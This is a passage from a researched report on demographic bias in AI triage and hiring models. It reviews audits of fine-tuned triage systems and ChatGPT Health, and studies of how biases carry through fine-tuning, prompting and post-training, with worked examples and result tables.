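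These signs are obvious, and the fine-tuned model may have become less sensitive to subtler ones. When the added line said that an ambulance crew had called ahead, the base model raised the urgency in 27.6% of cases and the fine-tuned model in only 4.3%. For concerns about the child's safety at home, the figures were 33.0% and 3.7%. Aljohani and colleagues acknowledge that both facts can matter clinically. The prompt had told the models to disregard home safety, so the fine-tuned model was following instructions. However, nobody checked whether the base model's higher urgency ratings would have been right.

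Fine-tuning also made the model more likely to lower a child's urgency in response to crowding, which has no bearing on how ill the child is. When the line described an overnight or weekend surge of patients, the fine-tuned model lowered the urgency in 10.5% of cases, compared with 7.1% for the base model. The model may have learned this from the hospital's records, but the audit did not trace the cause.

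The fine-tuned model was even steadier on the audit's external test, 245 cases in the style of the ESI handbook. However, these appear to be the same 245 teaching cases the model was trained on, so this result adds little evidence.

### Labels that raise the urgency

In Bordeaux, the women's records got less urgent triage levels, but large commercial models have often given disadvantaged groups more urgent ones. The main evidence comes from *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, April 2025). The researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers about triage, tests, treatment and mental health, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

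The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* explains that these differences did not match what doctors would recommend. The models also recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and no further tests more often for patients labelled as low-income.

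Higher urgency can harm a patient, since an invasive procedure carries risks and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment could distract staff from a physical illness. If the two findings combine, a poor patient could reach a doctor quickly but miss the scan that would have found the problem.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test with GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases and found the same pattern, with no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

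Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a chest X-ray model that learns much as CLIP does, by matching X-rays with radiologists' reports. Compared with board-certified radiologists, the model underdiagnosed marginalised groups, and Black women were among those it missed most often. If a hospital used such a model to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, the patients it missed would wait longer. Unlike the label tests, this study compares different people, so it cannot show that race or sex alone changed the result.

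### ChatGPT Health and the models of early 2026

Audits of triage products in use are as rare as audits of hiring products. The clearest example is an audit of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to advise the public rather than hospital staff. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, about 40 million people were using it daily within weeks.

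In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health with 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether there was a barrier to getting care, and whether the message included a remark such as someone playing down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now.

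In clear-cut cases that needed a doctor within two days, the model under-triaged 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% for other patients. The rates were also 17.0% for women and 14.3% for men. Neither difference was statistically significant, but each comparison had only 112 responses per group. The estimated odds of under-triage were 1.96 times as high for Black patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53, which includes both no effect and a very large one. The test was too small to detect a shift like the one in Bordeaux.

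The remarks had a much clearer effect. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one.

Press coverage focused on a different figure, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. This figure comes from 64 responses about two conditions. Of these, 33 under-triaged the emergency, and 28 of the 33 were about the same asthma attack. In another 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never under-triaged.

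The 52% figure depends on how the researchers asked. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the emergencies behind that figure, the models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format. The rate was 50% when they answered a patient's message in their own words and 21% when they answered the same message with a single letter. All the free-text answers scored as failures advised the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as one level too low.

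This part of the work used only one version of each patient, so it doesn't measure bias. But changing the format shifted the error rate by 33 points, about thirty times the effect of the patient's sex in Bordeaux. Comparisons between groups or models therefore have to use the same format.

### Whether any patient came to harm

None of these studies shows harm to a patient, because no model's answer decided anyone's care. The tests of ChatGPT Health and its rivals used invented patients. Omar and colleagues attached invented backgrounds to their cases, while the Bordeaux and children's hospital audits altered real records. Only the X-ray study compared models with doctors on real, unaltered patient data, and it also used past cases.

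Guerra-Adames and colleagues roughly estimate that a shift of 1.1 points would mean about 110,000 additional less urgent ratings for women each year in France, where women make 48% of the roughly 20.9 million annual emergency visits. They warn against taking this as a count of people harmed. The estimate assumes that bedside nurses behave as the model does, and a less urgent rating often changes nothing.

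A proposed study could come closer to an answer. Doctors would triage both the original and the sex-swapped notes without knowing which were the originals, and researchers would link the affected cases to waiting times, treatment and outcomes. They would have to separate the results by type of complaint, because moving a sprained ankle from level 4 to level 5 may make the patient wait an extra hour, while moving chest pain from level 2 to level 3 could be fatal.

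## What fine-tuning removes and what it leaves

Fine-tuning made the children's hospital's triage model much steadier, while most of the imbalance between women and men in the Bordeaux model seems to have come from the hospital's records. An organisation that fine-tunes a pretrained model therefore needs to know which of the model's old associations will survive. That depends largely on whether anything in its own data would cause training to change them.

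### Why training can leave a weight untouched

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with logistic regression. This kind of model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a training example with features *x* and a label *y* of 1 or 0, the gradient of the penalty is

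(σ(w·x) − y) x.

The gradient measures how the penalty changes with each weight, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The part in brackets is a single number, the model's error on that example. Every step is therefore a multiple of *x*, so if a feature is zero in the example, its weight does not change.

Suppose an employer takes over a screening model with two features. Skill has a weight of 1.0, and a group cue, membership of a men's rugby club, has a weight of 0.8. The employer fine-tunes the model on 500 old applications, none of which mentions the club. The cue is zero in all of them, so its weight stays at 0.8 however long the training runs. An applicant with a total score of 0 has a probability of 0.50. If the same applicant mentions the club, the score rises to 0.8 and the probability to 0.69. With a cutoff of 0.6, this applicant gets an interview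 only if they mention the club. Checking the model's accuracy on other old applications would not reveal this, because none of those mentions the club either.

Now suppose that half the old applications mention the club, and that members are just as likely to be suitable as other people with the same skill. Half of the applicants with a skill score of 0 are suitable, so the model should predict 0.50 for the club members among them, but it predicts 0.69 on average. The gradient on the cue's weight therefore averages 0.19 per member, or 0.095 across all applicants with that score. With a learning rate (the multiplier that sets the size of each step) of 0.5, the first step cuts the weight from 0.8 to about 0.75. Later steps get smaller as the predictions improve, but the weight keeps falling towards zero. If only one applicant in 50 mentioned the club, the first step would cut the weight only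 to 0.798.

A cue that appears in every example is also a problem. Most models have an intercept, a constant that they add to every score. If all the past applicants were club members, training would change the intercept and the cue's weight by the same amount at every step, because both would affect every score equally. An intercept of 0 and a weight of 0.8 would become −0.4 and 0.4. The predictions for club members would be right, but an equally skilled person outside the club would get 0.40 instead of 0.50. Unlearning the association requires examples with and without the cue, among both suitable and unsuitable applicants.

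### Where the argument weakens

Deep networks differ from this example in several ways. Full fine-tuning changes the early layers, which compute all the later features, so it can strengthen or weaken a cue that never appears in the new data. Few cues are completely absent from that data. "Rugby club" probably shares features with "team" and "captain", so changing those features would affect it too. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whether or not its feature appears.

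Last-layer fine-tuning usually starts by replacing the old final layer with random weights, as Salman and colleagues did in their experiments. This removes the old weight of 0.8 but not the feature it was attached to. The new layer may come to rely on that feature because it overlaps with something useful. An association can survive fine-tuning in this way, but finding out how often that happens takes experiments.

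### Planted squares, old faces and chain-link fences

Salman and colleagues first planted an artificial association between dogs and a small yellow square. They added the square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and trained networks on the result. After fine-tuning these networks for other tasks, they added the square to pictures the networks had classified correctly and counted how many answers became wrong. They also tested associations between things that really appear together in photographs.

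| Association from pretraining | Fine-tuning data | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square with dogs | No squares | Carried over | Carried over, but less |
| Yellow square with dogs | Squares spread at random over all classes | Partly remained | Removed |
| People with dogs | Cats and dogs, no people | Carried over | Carried over |
| Men with old faces, women with young ones | Equal numbers of old and young men and women | Remained | Remained |
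| Chain-link pattern with fences | Ten classes of everyday pictures, no fences | Carried over | Carried over |

The results for the square fit the argument well. The association survived when the new data contained no squares. When squares appeared at random in the data, full fine-tuning removed the association, but last-layer fine-tuning could not, probably because the square disturbed features that the new layer needed for other purposes.

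The number of dog pictures with a square had no clear effect on how much of the association carried over. If this holds for other associations, the frequency of a stereotype in the pretraining data is a poor guide to the risk after fine-tuning. However, most of these experiments used ResNet-18. Other network designs were less sensitive to the square after full fine-tuning, so the results may overstate the risk for those designs.

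The chain-link result is more worrying because nobody planted that association. The researchers fine-tuned an ordinary ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, then laid a chain-link pattern over the test pictures. The network's answers shifted heavily towards one class, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 was unaffected. Fine-tuning did not remove the association, because none of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures contained the pattern.

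The experiment with faces does not fit the simple argument. The pretraining data had 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 old men. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to tell old faces from young ones, using 2,500 photographs of each group, so that gender no longer helped to predict age. Yet the network remained more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced data, even when fine-tuning could change all layers. The network may have learned features that mix age and gender, since skin, hair and make-up can indicate both, whereas a yellow square is unrelated to what a dog looks like.

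### How much new data it takes

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, examined when associations carry over. They trained one network to tell men from women so that it would learn strongly gendered features. They also trained three control networks, one each to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 photographs to recognise one of 11 attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. For each attribute, they compared the false positive rates for women and men, which are the shares of people without the attribute whom the network labelled as having it.

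The gendered network ended up no more biased than the most biased control on seven attributes, but more biased on the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags).

Inheritance was more likely when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the fine-tuning data, because gender then still helped to predict it. It was also more likely when the attribute was harder to learn than gender. Eye bags, for example, are harder to recognise than glasses, so a network may use gender to predict them. In a regression, the coefficients were 2.19 for correlation (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for relative ease of learning (0.27 to 2.34). Both factors probably matter, but with only 22 observations the size of each effect is very uncertain.

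The amount of fine-tuning data mattered too. For earrings, the gap between women and men was about the same in the gendered and control networks once they were fine-tuned on about 512 photographs. For eye bags, it took about 4,096. Networks trained from scratch were fairer than either until the researchers used the full collection of about 130,000 photographs, but they were less accurate. These numbers are not safe minimums for other tasks. More photographs helped here because they showed both men and women, with and without the attribute.

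Wang and Russakovsky then reduced the bias by changing the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned MoCo, a network pretrained on unlabelled pictures, on data with different shares of women. Women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in the test photographs. In the table, AUC is the probability that the network scores a random person with eye bags higher than a random person without them. A negative gap means more false positives among men.

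| Women among people with eye bags in the fine-tuning data | AUC | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test data | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Raising the share from 20% to 30% cut the gap by two-fifths without reducing accuracy, but it required new photographs. Giving more weight to some of the existing photographs also helped. Weighting them to imitate a 40% share cut the gap from −0.45 to −0.17, while AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.86. Larger changes were necessary when there were only 128 photographs.

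The table doesn't show how much inherited bias the method removed, because the fine-tuning data also linked eye bags with men. An employer may not mind, since the correction reduces the gap whether it came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

The same approach can make up for groups or places that are missing from the pretraining data. ImageNet's pictures come mostly from richer parts of the world. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned an ImageNet network on 128 pictures, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a more geographically varied collection of household objects. The network's top five predictions included the right object for 8.4% of Dollar Street pictures, compared with 13.1% for a network pretrained on more varied data. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20% brought the ImageNet network to 21.7%, so adding about 13 more Dollar Street pictures improved accuracy more than pretraining on more varied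 data did.

Balanced data worked here but not for old and young faces. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That can be at most part of the explanation, because the link between gender and age also survived full fine-tuning. The choice of attributes may matter more. Wang and Russakovsky tested only attributes that look the same in men and women, so they left out "young". Many decisions about people are closer to judging age from a face, since different people can describe the same skill differently on a CV.

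### The bias transfer hypothesis in language models

The bias transfer hypothesis is that stereotypes learned in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. If this is true, removing those stereotypes from a pretrained model once would help everyone who later fine-tunes it.

Steed and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. They fine-tuned it to identify occupations from the biographies in *Bias in Bios* and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they measured how strongly the model linked each occupation to "she" or "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". After fine-tuning, they divided the true positive rate for "she" biographies by the rate for "he" biographies.

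The researchers then tried to remove the association before fine-tuning by deleting the directions in the embeddings that encode gender. The model's preference for one pronoun over the other shrank, but the results on biographies barely changed. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography. Even when they applied the correction at 50 times the standard strength, the gaps across occupations correlated at 0.96 with the original gaps.

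Occupations with a stronger association before fine-tuning tended to have larger gaps afterwards, with a correlation of 0.43. But the share of women in each occupation's fine-tuning biographies explained most of this relationship. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies corresponded to a 6.5% rise in the ratio of true positive rates. Weakening the pretrained association as much as the clean-up did for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

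Balancing the biographies by gender did not fix the gaps. The researchers dropped biographies until each occupation had as many women as men, and the pattern of gaps still had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. They argue that the counts are only a proxy for what the model learns from the text. Dropping half the women's biographies from nursing, for example, does not change how the remaining ones describe the work.

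Pretraining had a clearer effect on the detection of toxic comments. Models often flag harmless comments that contain identity terms such as "gay", so the researchers removed all mentions of these terms from the fine-tuning data. When they started from random weights, the resulting pattern of bias was almost unrelated to the original (a correlation of 0.09), but when they started from the pretrained model, most of the pattern remained (0.93). We would expect this from the rugby club example, because the fine-tuning data no longer contained the terms and so could not correct what the model had already learned about them.

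Removing a word from the fine-tuning examples can preserve the model's inherited associations with it, and these can affect the model's decisions if the word still appears in the cases it later judges. An employer that removes certain words from old CVs before training should also remove them from new applications before the model scores them.

### A clean-up that partly carried over

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) had more success reducing a model's bias in advance. They changed how RoBERTa used its embeddings on a first task, rather than editing the embeddings themselves. One method penalized the model when deleting a group word, such as "Muslim", changed its prediction. Another trained a second network to guess a personal attribute from RoBERTa's internal values, and trained RoBERTa to make that guess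 fail. The researchers then discarded the final layer and fine-tuned the rest on a new task without further bias correction.

The table shows results for two collections of posts labelled for hate speech, one from the social network Gab and one from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The scores come from 77,000 template sentences that mention various groups. Each score adds up the differences between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, so lower is better.

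| Training | Final task: Gab | Final task: Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Final task only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Other collection first, no correction | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Other collection first, with correction | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final task only, with correction | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The corrected models did much better than models trained only on the final task, mostly because they were also trained on a second hate speech collection. The correction lowered the scores by only 1.8 and 1.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Its effect was clearer when the researchers used one half of the Gab collection for each stage. Extra training alone gave a score of 17.7, and adding the correction lowered it to 10.0.

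Gender bias was harder to correct. When the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points without earlier training on another task. Training first on biographies raised the gap to 10.5, and the correction lowered it only to 9.3. Trying to correct several kinds of bias in one model also gave unstable results.

Correcting bias on the final task was usually much more effective than correcting an earlier model, as the last row of the table shows. The one exception was a collection of toxic tweets, where correcting an earlier model reduced false alarms about posts in African American English and direct correction did not. Jin and colleagues recommend correcting the earlier model mainly because it takes fewer resources and does not require every user to collect sensitive data.

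### Why the results differ

The amount of fine-tuning data explains much of the apparent conflict. *Bias in Bios* has about 400,000 biographies, roughly a hundred times as many examples as the pretrained networks needed to converge on eye bags. Even scrubbed biographies contain many proxies for gender. With so many relevant examples, the task data should outweigh the pretraining. An employer with 500 old CVs has far less data and can't expect the same result.

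More training data helps only if it covers the cue. The chain-link pattern and the associations with the deleted identity terms survived large amounts of training because the data didn't cover them.

Training more layers makes it possible to remove an inherited association but does not guarantee it. Full fine-tuning removed the association with the randomly placed squares, but not the link between gender and age. Freezing layers does not reliably preserve a correction. When Jin and colleagues froze the layers they had already corrected, bias rose in two of three tests, perhaps because the model then had to rely on simpler cues for the new task.

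The studies also measured different things. Salman and colleagues added a square or a pattern to the same picture, which is close to a matched-pair audit. Steed and colleagues compared biographies of different people, who may describe the same work differently, so a gap between groups can remain even if fine-tuning removes every inherited association. The biography results are good evidence that pretraining was not the main cause of the gaps, but weaker evidence about whether changing "he" to "she" in one biography would change the answer.

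None of this shows that associations generally disappear when someone adapts a model. Sivakumar and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion from earlier work on the hypothesis, especially for prompted models.

### Whether suppressed associations come back

RoBERTa is small by current standards. Most organisations now start with a chat model whose developer has trained it to avoid stereotyped answers, and further fine-tuning might undo that training.

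Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (*Efficiency vs. Alignment*, 2025) fine-tuned four chat models from Meta, Mistral, Google and Alibaba, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on harmless conversations. After discarding versions that no longer worked properly, they tested 235 fine-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions about social groups. In one example, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths class, and the model must choose who is bad at maths. If the text gives no clue, the right answer is "unknown".

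On questions without a clue, accuracy fell by 13 percentage points or more in a quarter of the versions. In the worst quarter of the versions of Meta's Llama, it fell by at least 30 points. Across all the questions, the largest losses were on those about sexual orientation and nationality, and the categories that started out fairest tended to worsen the most. Fine-tuning on programming exercises also reduced accuracy on the questions without a clue, so the loss can occur even when the new data doesn't mention people.

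These results are consistent with suppressed associations coming back, but they do not prove it. A model that chooses "unknown" less often must choose a person more often, and it could do so without following a stereotype. Google's Gemma, for example, became less accurate on these questions while its bias score improved. Categories with high initial scores could also fall further. Showing that old associations had returned would require comparing the fine-tuned models with versions from before the developers' post-training, which the researchers did not test.

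The fine-tuning method had a large effect. IA3, which freezes the original weights and learns a few numbers that scale the model's internal values, was the least disruptive. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices, came next. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning were the most disruptive. They also freeze the weights but, unlike ordinary prompting, learn a string of numbers to put before the user's text. The starting model mattered too, and Alibaba's Qwen was disrupted the least.

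Fine-tuning can also create an association from unobjectionable examples. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small chat models on about 1,000 questions and answers in which selection by sex is normal, such as choosing animals for breeding. They then asked the models about equality between people. A judging model rated 0.6% to 3.4% of the answers as unacceptable before this training and 29.2% to 51.1% afterwards.

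Checking the training examples one by one would not prevent this, because each example is fine in its own context. A similar case involved 391 ordinary examples from Dolly, a public training collection, including questions such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on them gave more unacceptable answers than models trained on random Dolly examples when asked questions such as which group of job applicants to avoid.

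In a parallel experiment on privacy, as with the images, examples of the right kind helped more than a large number of others. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce the problem, but adding 50 good answers to questions about users' private data brought it back to its original level.

It is less clear how deeply fine-tuning can change what a model learned in pretraining. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied arbitrary preferences in OLMo 3. When they asked an early post-trained version for a random popular butterfly, it always chose the monarch. They called a preference deep if it usually persisted when they reworded the question, and shallow if it did not. Deep preferences appeared on 9.8% of questions after pretraining and 12.6% after all post-training, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. *Planted in Pretraining,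 Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also traces the pattern of a model's cognitive biases mainly to pretraining.

Vo and colleagues then fine-tuned the early version on varied answers to just 60 questions. Across the full set of 4,442 questions, the share with deep preferences fell from 10.8% to 6.3%, and the share with shallow ones fell from 25.0% to 14.7%. Both shares fell by about two-fifths, although Vo and colleagues conclude that deep preferences are harder to remove because their share fell by fewer percentage points. The results are encouraging evidence that a small amount of training can weaken preferences from pretraining, but a preference for monarch butterflies may be easier to change than an association about people.

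Studies of fine-tuning aimed directly at social bias give mixed results:

- In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025), it improved three models in all seven categories tested.
- *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that training on text with the groups swapped works well on some datasets and categories but carries over poorly to others.
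- The experiments in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) suggest that much of the apparent improvement from debiased text came from the fine-tuning itself, as in Jin and colleagues' hate speech experiments.

Some tests can also miss the bias that remains. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites research in which further training on people's preferences reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias. A model may therefore learn to answer "unknown" to an obvious question about stereotypes and still treat two otherwise identical applications differently.

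### Choosing how to fine-tune

A hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on its old nursing applications should first list the cues that may appear in future applications, such as names, colleges, clubs and career gaps, and count how often each appears among successful and unsuccessful applicants. If a cue never appears, or appears in every application, training cannot teach the model to ignore it. The hospital can add the missing examples or, failing that, should remove the cue from both the training data and new applications.

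Balancing the groups does not help if the labels are biased, like the recruiters' scores for male nursing applicants. Ordinary training can even make such a bias worse. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) note in *RobustDebias* that minimising the average error often amplifies social bias in BERT models. They instead use distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for good results in the worst case rather than on average.

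Fine-tuning only the last layer takes little compute and data, but it keeps every feature from pretraining, including those that mix skill with gender. Fine-tuning all the layers can change those features, but Kumar and colleagues found that it can be less accurate on cases unlike the training data. With a few hundred applications, the hospital could reasonably train both versions and compare them on pairs of applications that differ in only one cue. For a large chat model, LoRA or IA3 is a better starting point than prompt-tuning.

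If the hospital adds a bias correction, it should also fine-tune a copy of the model on the same data without the correction. Otherwise it may credit the correction with an improvement that any further training would have produced. It should also check for bias on attributes the correction did not target. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested ten models with four bias-reduction methods that do not require fine-tuning, and found that reducing one kind of bias often made another worse. The hospital needs to repeat these checks whenever it retrains the model, even if the new data have nothing to do with gender or race.

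If an association remains despite good coverage and full fine-tuning, the hospital can try a different pretrained model or train one from scratch. Training from scratch is usually the last resort, worth considering only if tests show that the association came from pretraining. In Steed and colleagues' experiment with biographies, doing without pretraining reduced accuracy from 86.3% to 80.4% and left the gaps between women and men almost unchanged.

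## What prompts and instruction training change

An employer may use a chat model without fine-tuning it, writing only a prompt and trusting that the developer's post-training has already dealt with the model's stereotypes.

Unlike fine-tuning, a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, because it only adds words to the text the model receives. Those words change the activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes the text, which can change how much a name or pronoun affects the output. The effect lasts only while the words are in the prompt. If a hospital includes "ignore gender" in its prompt for nursing posts but not for porter posts, the model will assess porter applicants with the same associations it had when the developer supplied it.

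### One measure with and without a prompt

Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple measured how much of a model's gender bias remains when a user prompts it to do a task. They tested four chat models (two sizes of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B) on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. The grammar shows which person the pronoun refers to in half the sentences and leaves it ambiguous in the other half.

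First they checked which occupation the model rated as the more probable continuation of the text. Then they asked a multiple-choice question, with "Unknown" as a third option. In both settings they calculated the same number for each of 40 occupations:

selection bias = rate of choosing the occupation when the pronoun is male − rate when it is female.

If a model chooses "nurse" for 20% of the sentences with "he" and 70% of those with "she", its selection bias for nurses is −50 points. Earlier studies measured bias one way in the original model and another way in the adapted model, so a weak correlation between the two could have resulted from the difference in measures alone.

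With the same measure in both settings, the correlation across occupations was at least 0.94 for every model. Asking the models to reason step by step did not lower the correlation. On questions about other social groups, the lowest correlation for any model was 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

Sivakumar and colleagues state that they make no claim about cause. The two tests also use the same weights and sentences, so a high correlation is expected unless the prompt has a drastic effect. The result therefore doesn't contradict Steed and colleagues, who found little carry-over after fine-tuning had changed the weights.

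All four chat models in the main comparison had already been through post-training, so the comparison also doesn't show how biased they were after pretraining alone. For two of them, Mistral and Falcon, the team tested the version from before post-training. Post-training cut Mistral's average selection bias from 40.9 to 34.1 points and Falcon's from 30.9 to 29.5. The correlation between the two versions was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon.

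### Smaller gaps in the same order

A correlation of 0.94 is compatible with a large improvement, because correlation ignores size. Suppose a prompt cuts every gap by four-fifths:

| | Selection bias without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −60 | −12 |
| Teacher | −20 | −4 |
| Carpenter | +50 | +10 |

The average size of the gap falls from 43 points to 9, but the correlation between the columns is exactly 1. The larger Llama model showed a similar pattern. Prompting cut its average bias from 22.0 points to 9.9, and the correlation was 0.94.

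The smaller Llama's bias fell from 27.7 points to 7.3 on sentences whose grammar determined the answer, but rose from 46.0 to 48.7 on sentences where it did not and "Unknown" was correct. Borderline job applications resemble the second kind, since their evidence does not determine the decision.

An employer should care first about the size of the gap, because that determines how many people lose an interview. But if the old pattern remains at a fifth of its strength, a differently worded prompt may bring it back to full strength.

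### Asking the model to be fair

Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of plain requests in an earlier version of the Apple work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*. Adding a sentence that asked the smaller Llama to promote gender equality lowered its average bias from 27.8 points to 25.8, while a prompt asking it to embrace misogyny raised the figure to 32.8. Across the four models, the correlation with the unprompted pattern stayed at 0.92 or more, whether the prompt discouraged or encouraged bias.

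The later study tried more elaborate methods. Asking the smaller Llama to explain the stereotypes first, or to reconsider its answer, made the bias slightly worse. Two other methods did much better on that model:

| Prompt | Average bias, Llama 8B | Correlation, Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 27.8 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Ask with neutral placeholders, then with the real words | 5.7 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
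| State the opposite stereotype as a fact | 18.1 | −0.62 | −0.80 | −0.56 | 0.87 |

The placeholder method nearly solved the problem for one model but left the pattern largely intact in the other three. The last method is to tell the model something like "all flutists are men, and all drummers are women". A negative correlation means the pattern across occupations has largely flipped. The larger Llama's correlation of −0.80 measures how closely the new pattern mirrors the old one, not the size of the reversed gaps. An employer could hardly defend telling a hiring model that all nurses are men.

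Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to such prompts. They base this on only four models, all now old, so a current model may do better. An employer would have to test its own prompt on its own model to find out.

### Swapping the instruction data

Post-training changes a model's weights, so it could in principle replace what the model learned earlier. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* describes an experiment designed to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction training. The researchers trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two collections of instruction data: Tulu-2, which consists largely of conversations, and Flan, which covers more than a thousand language tasks. They used three random seeds for each combination, which gave twelve models.

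They then scored every model on 32 cognitive biases. One is the framing effect, where a treatment with a 90% survival rate sounds better than one with a 10% mortality rate. Each score is the difference between the model's answers to a prompt with and without the misleading element, scaled from −1 to 1.

Models resembled those with the same pretraining more than those trained on the same instruction data, such as Flan, which suggests that the instruction data were not the main source of these biases. The researchers compared the groupings using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when items are closer to their own group than to the other. It was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Even the highest score is low, so the pretraining groups overlap a good deal. The scores fell in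 the same order for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

Before instruction training, the models showed little sign of some of these biases. One score measures how much a conclusion's believability affects a model's judgement of whether an argument is valid. For valid arguments, instruction training moved T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most T5 models still had positive scores and most OLMo models still had negative ones. This suggests that instruction training brought out the bias and that pretraining largely determined its direction.

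The two main models also differ in design and size, so "pretraining" here covers those differences as well as the text they learned from. The researchers used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Few of the 32 biases concern social groups, so the experiment is a useful precedent for hiring but not evidence about it.

### Hiring before and after post-training

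The largest comparison on hiring seems to show the opposite. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested nine base models, which had only been pretrained, and twenty post-trained models. They built CVs for 177 American occupations from official labour statistics and added a short block to each CV stating the person's gender, race and disability status. Each model made 70,800 choices, each between two applicants.

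Because the applicants in a pair differed in qualifications as well, the researchers separated the influences with a logistic regression:

ln [P(choose *i*) / P(choose *j*)] = Σ β × (difference between *i* and *j* on each characteristic).

Each β is the weight on one characteristic. For the post-trained models, the weights were +0.119 for being a woman, +0.079 for being Black and −0.066 for having a disability. Among equally qualified candidates, a woman would therefore beat a man about 53 times in 100, a Black candidate would beat a White one about 52 times, and a disabled candidate would beat one without a disability about 48 times.

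Ten of the post-trained models had a matching base model. Within these pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. Since the models in each pair share their pretraining, post-training must have caused the change, but this doesn't show that developers meant to teach their models to discriminate.

### Whether post-training is to blame

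Before post-training, though, the models barely responded to anything in the CVs. If a model follows a scoring rule for one choice in five and picks at random for the rest, all the weights in the regression will be much too small. If training then makes the model follow the same rule nearly every time, all the weights will grow by roughly the same factor, even though its preferences have not changed.

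The qualification weights grew by 235% to 352%. The table shows all the weights for the matched pairs, calculated from Wang and colleagues' published regression.

| Characteristic | Before | After | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
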